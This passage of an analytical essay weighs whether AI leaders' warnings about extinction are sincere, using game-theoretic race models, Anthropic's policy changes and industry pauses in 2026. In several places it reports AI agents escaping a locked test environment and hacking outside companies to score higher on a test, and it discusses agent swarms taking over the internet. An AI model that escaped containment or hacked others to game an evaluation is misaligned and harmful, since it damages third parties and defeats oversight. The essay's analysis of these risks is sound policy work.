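As those young companies grew, however, their leaders softened their warnings. When asked about his worst fears at a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman did not mention extinction, though he had in answer to a similar question that January. The only risk he named in a September 2024 essay was job losses. When a Fox News interviewer asked him that December about AI deciding to take over, he compared AI to powerful institutions and said "I think we know how to deal with that", as long as no one person or company had far more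 power than everyone else. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 about how well things could go, and told an interviewer the next month that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

The softening makes the earlier warnings look less sincere, but it does not fit the advertising theory either. If warnings attracted capital, the leaders had more reason to give them as the sums grew. Perhaps warnings help an unknown laboratory find investors but later frighten its customers and regulators. The leaders may also have changed their minds about the immediate danger. In November 2024, Amodei told a conference that existing models were "not smart enough" or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk, Fortune (2024) reported.

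By September 2026 his message had reversed. He told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and that "we need to slow down". Anthropic was then weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The timing looks suspicious, but the evidence of danger had also grown. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had hacked into other organisations. Either commercial interest or real fear could therefore explain why he spoke up that month.

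### Rules for rivals

The suspicion of regulatory capture fits Altman better than Amodei. In May 2023 Altman urged Congress to regulate AI and signed the statement on extinction. Around the same time he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI rules, but soon withdrew the threat. Tech Policy Press points out that those rules covered present-day matters such as copyright, privacy and policing. The Nation argues that the system Altman proposed would have protected incumbents, because only companies rich enough to invest in safety could have developed AI. That November he said that "current models are fine" and that heavy regulation was probably unnecessary even for the next couple of generations.

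Someone who feared only future models could sincerely hold all these positions. But they are also convenient, since a rule about models that nobody has built places no burden on AI companies today.

Anthropic's record is harder to explain as an attempt to shut out small competitors. In 2024 it backed a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals while sparing most start-ups.

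Amodei has faced the accusation that he warns about AI in order to control the industry. He vehemently denied it in a July 2025 podcast interview, according to Fortune (2025). A year later David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei defended himself on X (Kahn, 2026). His opponents have interests of their own. Andreessen, who has called regulating AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism", runs a firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

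### The September 2026 resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was leaving the industry altogether and thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

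Coxon also wrote that his bosses choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". If that is true, they were understating their fear in public, when someone using doom as advertising would exaggerate it. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt".

He gave up some money to leave. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He could have waited two more months, kept his first shares, and then posted the same thing. Other sources mention a shorter stay. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) repeats a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months, and *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) mentions a claim of six weeks.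 None of the three sources gives a value for the shares.

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so spreading fear could make him money if it raises the value of AI companies, or lose him money if it leads to restrictions. Even so, most people who didn't believe the warning would have waited for the shares, so his resignation is strong evidence of what he believes. It is only indirect evidence of what Amodei or Altman believes.

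The next day Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misaligned AI, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to prevent misalignment in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution".

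By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. paddo compares this with the 6 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, and thinks the difference came from the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. On 12 September Amodei published an essay warning that, unless companies spent more time on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. He called for slower development, but not a halt to training. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

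Axios found that people mostly took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The blunder is easier to believe, because an advertiser would want investors to hear that the product was enormously powerful, but not that the company had no plan for controlling it. Anthropic's official statement, in which the company cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", was much more like ordinary marketing.

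Sceptics also found signs of planning. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo interprets this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Sincere people also want publicity, so the planning is weak evidence of whether he was sincere.

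Stanciuc sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to think the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone. paddo is harder on Amodei, who accepted Coxon's diagnosis but not the temporary ban on more capable models that Coxon thought might be necessary. In paddo's view, agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". The CNN remark was indeed weak evidence of sincerity. Only a decision to give up some speed or revenue would help an outsider tell whether a chief executive is frightened or is voicing fear as a strategy.

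Axios offers another explanation, which fits the idea that the belief is abstract. People inside an AI company can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built before. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Researchers who have discussed such numbers for years may no longer hear them that way.

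### The critics' case

The best critics of the warnings don't accuse anyone of lying. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thinks it is a waste of time to speculate about what the chief executives believe. Whatever they believe, she argues, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harms AI already does. She notes that the September warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She adds that the same people are likely to profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety.

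Serazio (2026) gives Coxon a similar answer in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that the risks can be real and the warnings can still help to sell shares, "intentional or not". In his account, investors who are paying for the most valuable companies in history expect technology of matching power, and a warning that a system could wipe out civilisation suggests to them that it can also do routine office work such as email.

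In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but objects that they treat an AI system's "goals" as inner causes that could turn it against people. He considers such "goals" only a way of describing the system's regular behaviour. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Philip Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject.

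Lennard's argument depends on whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to other harms, not on what anyone believes, so evidence of sincerity cannot answer it. In September, such talk seems to have added to that attention. Axios reported that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, and presented the fear of extinction as a further political problem for the industry. The bill from Hawley and Murphy deals with hacking, a harm that has already happened. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares had fallen in the days around the warnings. A successful advertisement should have raised them, though a few days of trading prove little.

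Serazio's own research also complicates his argument. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies apparently don't use doom to sell to customers. His argument is stronger for investors, who may pay more for a small chance of owning a company that changes the world.

As for Seymour, an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers does damage whether or not it has goals in any deeper sense. Ball's point is the most useful for interpreting the September episode. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so public agreement among several of them is good evidence that the worry is common there but much weaker evidence that it is justified.

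### What each reading implies for liability

Suppose two chief executives tell the public that their next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. One believes it, while the other thinks the chance is 0.01% and is using the higher figure as advertising. Both also think there is a 5% chance of a hacking incident that would cost their company $10 billion in damages. As before, each company could pay at most $500 billion.

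| | Sincere leader | Leader marketing fear |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability for catastrophe | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Expected liability for hacking | $500 million | $500 million |
| Existing fear of catastrophe | Strong | Almost none |

A leader who warns of catastrophe only as marketing has no real fear of it to outweigh the prospect of paying damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may be the main thing that makes him careful. That threat would mostly make him guard against hacking and other ordinary harms, because he expects to pay little for a catastrophe he doesn't believe in. If the leaders are insincere, their decision to keep building is therefore no evidence that liability would fail to change their behavior.

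A leader who wants rules that burden his rivals can be expected to favour licensing and resist unlimited liability. A licence with a fixed price suits a large company, but strict liability suits it less because plaintiffs can take more from it, while a small rival may be too poor to pay damages. A large developer that asked for unlimited liability would be risking much more money than one that signed a statement about extinction, so its warning would be more credible.

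Leaders whose belief is too abstract to guide them may respond to liability more than their record suggests. A smoker who ignores the odds of cancer can still cut down when cigarette prices rise. Similarly, a rising insurance premium or a lawyer who refuses to approve a release could affect this year's plans even if the leaders' stated odds of catastrophe do not.

Leaders who sincerely believe their warnings expect the most liability, but they are still the hardest to deter. They already believe that going ahead could kill them and everyone they know, and they are doing it for some reason that, to them, outweighs that risk. Whether another $10 billion in expected damages would change their minds depends on that reason.

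## The argument that a rival would build it anyway

Some leaders keep building because they think stopping would achieve nothing, since somebody else would build the same technology. Altman reasoned this way in 2015, when he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In February 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* a similar reason for dropping a promise to pause. Futurism quotes him as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models "if competitors are blazing ahead".

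This is the replacement argument. Amodei makes a full version of it in his November essay, and it has four steps:

1. If this company stopped, others would soon build equally powerful AI.
2. Those others would be less careful.
3. A company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer through its research, its example and its advice to governments.
4. By taking part, the company therefore lowers the total risk, even if the total stays high.

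### How someone can fear AI and still want to build it

The conclusion is about marginal risk, which is how much one company's choice changes the total probability of catastrophe, given what its rivals would do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, includes a version of this idea. It uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that the company's own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway.

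A comment under a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives an example. If a leader thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well when his company builds it first, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then by his own estimate, stopping alone would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%.

A leader also has to consider how likely his company is to be first. Suppose the outcome depends on which company first builds a sufficiently powerful system. The leader gives his own company a 40% chance of being first, and thinks its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a rival's a 35% risk. The total risk is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35%, or 25%. If his company stops, a rival is certain to be first and the total rises to 35%. So he can believe that the chance of catastrophe is 25% and that it would be ten percentage points higher if his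 company stopped.

Amodei may also have far more confidence in himself than his p(doom) suggests. Another commenter guesses that he puts the risk below 1% if Anthropic gets there first. A leader who gave his own system a 1% risk and a rival's a 41% risk would put the total risk at 25% if he thought the rival had a 60% chance of getting there first.

So far the example leaves out the company's effect on its rivals. They may be taking a 35% risk only because they are rushing to keep up with it. If it left, they might slow down and take a 20% risk instead. In that case, the company adds five percentage points to the total risk by staying.

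| What the leader believes | Risk if his company continues | Risk if it stops | Marginal risk of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company is equally careful | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Rivals are less careful and would not change | 25% | 35% | −10 points |
| Rivals are less careful but would slow down without him | 25% | 20% | +5 points |

In general, let *w* be the company's chance of being first, *a* the risk from its own system, *b* the risk from a rival's system while the company competes, and *b*₀ the risk from a rival's system if the company stops. Then

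marginal risk of continuing = (*b* − *b*₀) − *w*(*b* − *a*).

The company lowers the total risk only if its chance of winning, multiplied by its advantage in carefulness, is greater than *b* − *b*₀, the risk that its presence adds to its rivals' systems. In the example, the benefit is 0.4 × 25, or ten points. If the company's research and the example it sets make its rivals safer, the added risk is smaller and can be negative.

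A p(doom) of 25% fits every row of the table, so an outsider can't infer from it whether a leader thinks he is making things better or worse. A leader who thinks the middle row is correct has no reason to stop, even if he cares only about his own survival.

### Whether others would build it, and less carefully

There is good evidence that rivals would keep building. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, another company would probably match its best models within the year.

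Even a three-month delay should help somewhat if Amodei (2026) is right about the value of extra time. He says in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that another year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent the time on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

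Every developer can argue that a rival would build it anyway. If there are five developers, each may be right that the other four would continue without it, yet all five could stop the race by leaving together. The argument can therefore excuse one company for staying, but it can't show that the industry has no choice. It is also a poor argument against a law that binds all five.

The claim that rivals would be less careful is weaker, because nearly anyone can believe they are more careful than their rivals. If the leaders of all five companies now think their own is the most careful, at least four are wrong. Musk testified that he helped start OpenAI because he distrusted Larry Page of Google. Amodei worked closely with Altman before co-founding Anthropic, and a LessWrong commenter gathers that he came away with little confidence in Altman's judgement. In both cases, people who thought the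 existing developers were not careful enough added another competitor.

Recent accidents suggest that some companies' systems are riskier than others', but perhaps not by much. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei calls it a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If a rival's system were only five points riskier than the company's own, the benefit of competing in the example would fall from ten points to two, and speeding up the race even slightly would eliminate it.

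### Influence from the front

Amodei hopes the industry will respond to Anthropic with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press.

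Anthropic's safety policy is the best example of a developer influencing its rivals and the law. According to Anthropic (2026), it published the first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that now have such a framework, and trace parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks. Anthropic probably would not have had this much influence as a research charity with no models of its own.

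Other hopes for the policy failed. Anthropic had expected that clear evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out.

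Amodei admits that although a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He thinks the practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate, so he considers this a poor trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the Race to the Top works to some extent from second place.

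That last point damages the argument, because if a company can influence others from just behind the leader, its influence is a reason to stay close to the frontier but not to push it forward. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. But he does not estimate how much safer or faster Anthropic has made its rivals, and whether Anthropic raises or lowers risk overall depends on both.

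### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition alone could lead developers to neglect safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.

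The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one lowers it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. However, it was going to win with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting precautions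 when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

They also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where everyone knows everyone's. Setting *μ* to 1 in their formulas, so that skipping all precautions can make up for any difference in capability, gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
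|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column. It can lower the danger, though, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

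More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know how capable they are, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team also knows its rivals' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as it can without being overtaken. If it leads by *Δ* and the level of enmity between teams is *e*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Frontier developers can see one another's releases and are often only months apart, which resembles this case more than the one where teams know nothing about capabilities.

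The enmity parameter fits much of what AI leaders say about their rivals. Sutskever and Brockman feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Musk, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Both positions reflect a fear that the wrong party will win. In the model, such fears make everyone take more risks, even when the fears are reasonable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

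In the model, a team's withdrawal usually makes the race safer, which counts against the replacement argument. When enmity is total and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 75%. But this result depends partly on the model's assumptions. All the teams share the same values, so none is more careful by nature, and none can make another safer by example. The model also doesn't include the passage of time, so a slower race doesn't give anyone longer to learn how to make AI safe. Nor does it include a government. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in enmity between pairs of teams, uncertainty about how safe a given precaution is, and any gradual process by which teams react to one another. The harmful knowledge in the model is about rivals' capabilities, so the model gives no reason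 to oppose inspecting their precautions.

A small extension of the model suggests that a promise to be careful could reduce the risk. With two teams, *μ* and *e* both at 1, and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is normally 50%. If one team promises complete safety whatever happens and the other believes it, the other team doesn't need to cut as many corners to win, and its best choice of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%, and the cautious team still wins a third of the time. The cautious team also does better by its own standards, because its chance of a safe success rises from a quarter to a third.

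The promise works much less well with three teams. The other two still have to race each other, so the chance of disaster falls only from 67% to about 50%, roughly what it would be if the cautious team had withdrawn. The cautious team's chance of winning drops to about 4%. Being careful alone can therefore make sense against one rival, but against several it is close to dropping out of the race, which is the problem Anthropic says it faces.

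### What would count as willingness to slow down

A leader who accepts the replacement argument in good faith should be willing to slow down if his rivals do. Suppose he has one rival and thinks the chance of catastrophe depends on their choices as follows:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **His company slows** | 10% | 30% |
| **His company races** | 15% | 25% |

If he cares only about avoiding catastrophe, he should cooperate conditionally, slowing down when he expects the rival to slow down and racing when he expects it to race. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. That would be true of this leader only if being ahead mattered more to him than avoiding five extra points of risk. A conditional cooperator would slow down given proof that his rivals had, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma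 would keep racing despite that proof unless he also faced a penalty.

An indifferent leader would race even if his rival slowed down. He might still praise a joint slowdown if he thought it would never happen. The useful evidence is therefore whether leaders accept inspection, support rules that would bind them, and give anything up.

### Anthropic's February change

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind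 had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

The old promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor recklessly building something likely to cause imminent catastrophe. A later version let it do so if a competitor was merely about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, that exception had become the policy's main rationale.

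In its place, Anthropic stated two conditions under which it would delay a highly capable model. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic kept an appendix on these commitments in its July revision.

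The appendix promises conditional cooperation, but an indifferent company that wanted to sound responsible could have written the same thing. A single reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others, and in a close race Anthropic will rarely have a clear lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first, partly because an actual pause would have been a credible signal that might have pushed others to act, but they came to view it more favourably. They think the old promise, with its exit clause, would have given a company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish its assessment of the absolute risk, and its board and a trust with a role in its governance must approve any decision based mainly on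 marginal risk. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, have been pushing harder for regulation.

### From the employees' letter to the September essay

Anthropic began to push harder on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) explained that such tools would have to verify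 that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter and lists prominent signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Musk's company was notably absent.

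Signing was easy, because the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could agree to it. Nate Soares, who wants the field shut down, called it soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately. The comparison shows how strange it is to keep building AI at such odds, but engineers can close a bridge without worrying that a competitor will open a worse one next to it. The replacement argument is that an AI company that stopped would only make way for a less careful rival.

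Amodei went further in September and asked for a slowdown to begin, because AI had started to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with evaluators.

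Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said the same day that they agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, *The New York Times*). Letting in the outside evaluators is better evidence than these endorsements that a company would keep to a slowdown, because a company that planned to cheat would not want outsiders to be able to notice.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He says its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it warns investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still sign contracts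 that would make one very expensive, but each such contract gives it another reason to hope the slowdown doesn't happen.

### Pauses that companies made alone

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in 2026. Axios reported in July that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

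None of these pauses depended on what rivals did, and at least two followed a failure of control. They are therefore weak evidence that companies would slow down if their rivals did, since even a leader who did not fear extinction might stop work on a system that had just broken into other companies' computers. But the pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI paused some of its most important work for days or weeks and was still one of the leading developers in November.

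On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the figure. Research continues during the delay, so most of the company's progress does not stop.

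The group expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule for everyone would achieve far more than anything Anthropic has done alone.

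One LessWrong reader asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and have other uses for its computers. Others replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and that an employee would probably expose a sham. If the two-to-three-day estimate is right, the delay slows Anthropic's technical progress only a little, so it is a weaker signal than six weeks suggests. It may still cost Anthropic revenue, because the next model will reach customers later.

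The evidence for conditional cooperation is strongest for Anthropic, which has accepted inspection, asked for laws that would bind it, and slowed down somewhat without waiting for its rivals. The evidence for OpenAI consists more of statements and of pauses after accidents. Musk's and Hassabis's September endorsements were only statements. This evidence doesn't rule out that leading companies want a slowdown because it would keep them ahead.

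### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The worry behind such a claim is reasonable, because a slowdown could leave paying customers with worse AI while the companies save on research, whatever its purpose. Drivers would be harmed in the same way if four car makers agreed to stop improving their engines.

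The obvious reply is that the leaders publicly stated the same opinion, which is not the same as making a deal. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government limit on everyone would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than a private agreement.

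The suit makes the replacement argument a little stronger. If competitors risk damages by agreeing to slow down together, each has to decide alone or wait for the government, which is when the argument is strongest. In this case, the threat of liability could make AI companies less cautious.

### "Not a safe AI company"

In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and people who want AI to develop faster. More than a thousand people signed within a week.

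Someone who accepts the replacement argument can agree with much of this. In the earlier example, the leader's own system was dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, but his company still lowered the total risk by ten percentage points. Similarly, Anthropic's policy commits the company to admitting when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

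This defence works only if Anthropic is lowering the total, which those who accuse it of racing dispute. A company that develops self-improving AI to avoid losing to rivals gives them the same reason to develop it. Amodei replies that the law should stop all of them from going too far. He calls full self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company", and his proposed waiting period is meant to prevent it. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's main safeguard against its own part in the race is a 14-day wait that it describes as an experiment.

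### Whether a pause would make others stop

Lifland rejects the assumption that rivals would carry on. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his proposal, American companies would resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then only as slowly as they can without losing.

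Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is not much longer than the lead he thinks American companies sometimes have over Chinese ones. Lifland expects the work to take many years. No American lead would last that long, so on his view an agreement with China is probably necessary however carefully American companies behave. If he is right, a company that is more careful than its rivals achieves very little, because it too would finish its system before anyone knew how to make it safe.

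Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only the first objection depends on what rivals would do. He considers a pause undesirable because of AI's "great benefits", a reason a leader could give even with no competitors.

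## The argument that the benefits outweigh the risk

Amodei wants those benefits partly for personal reasons. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and make economies grow much faster. In his September essay, he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, though he also calls building it too fast "reckless".

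Someone who expects this much good from AI might accept a large chance of disaster to get it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes Amodei as betting on the 75% chance he gives to things going "really, really well". Altman, however, has said publicly that no gamble with humanity is acceptable.

Whether building AI is worth the risk depends not only on the odds of catastrophe but also on how much people stand to gain and what they would have had without AI.

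### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth in consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using AI also carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone, and society has to choose when to stop.

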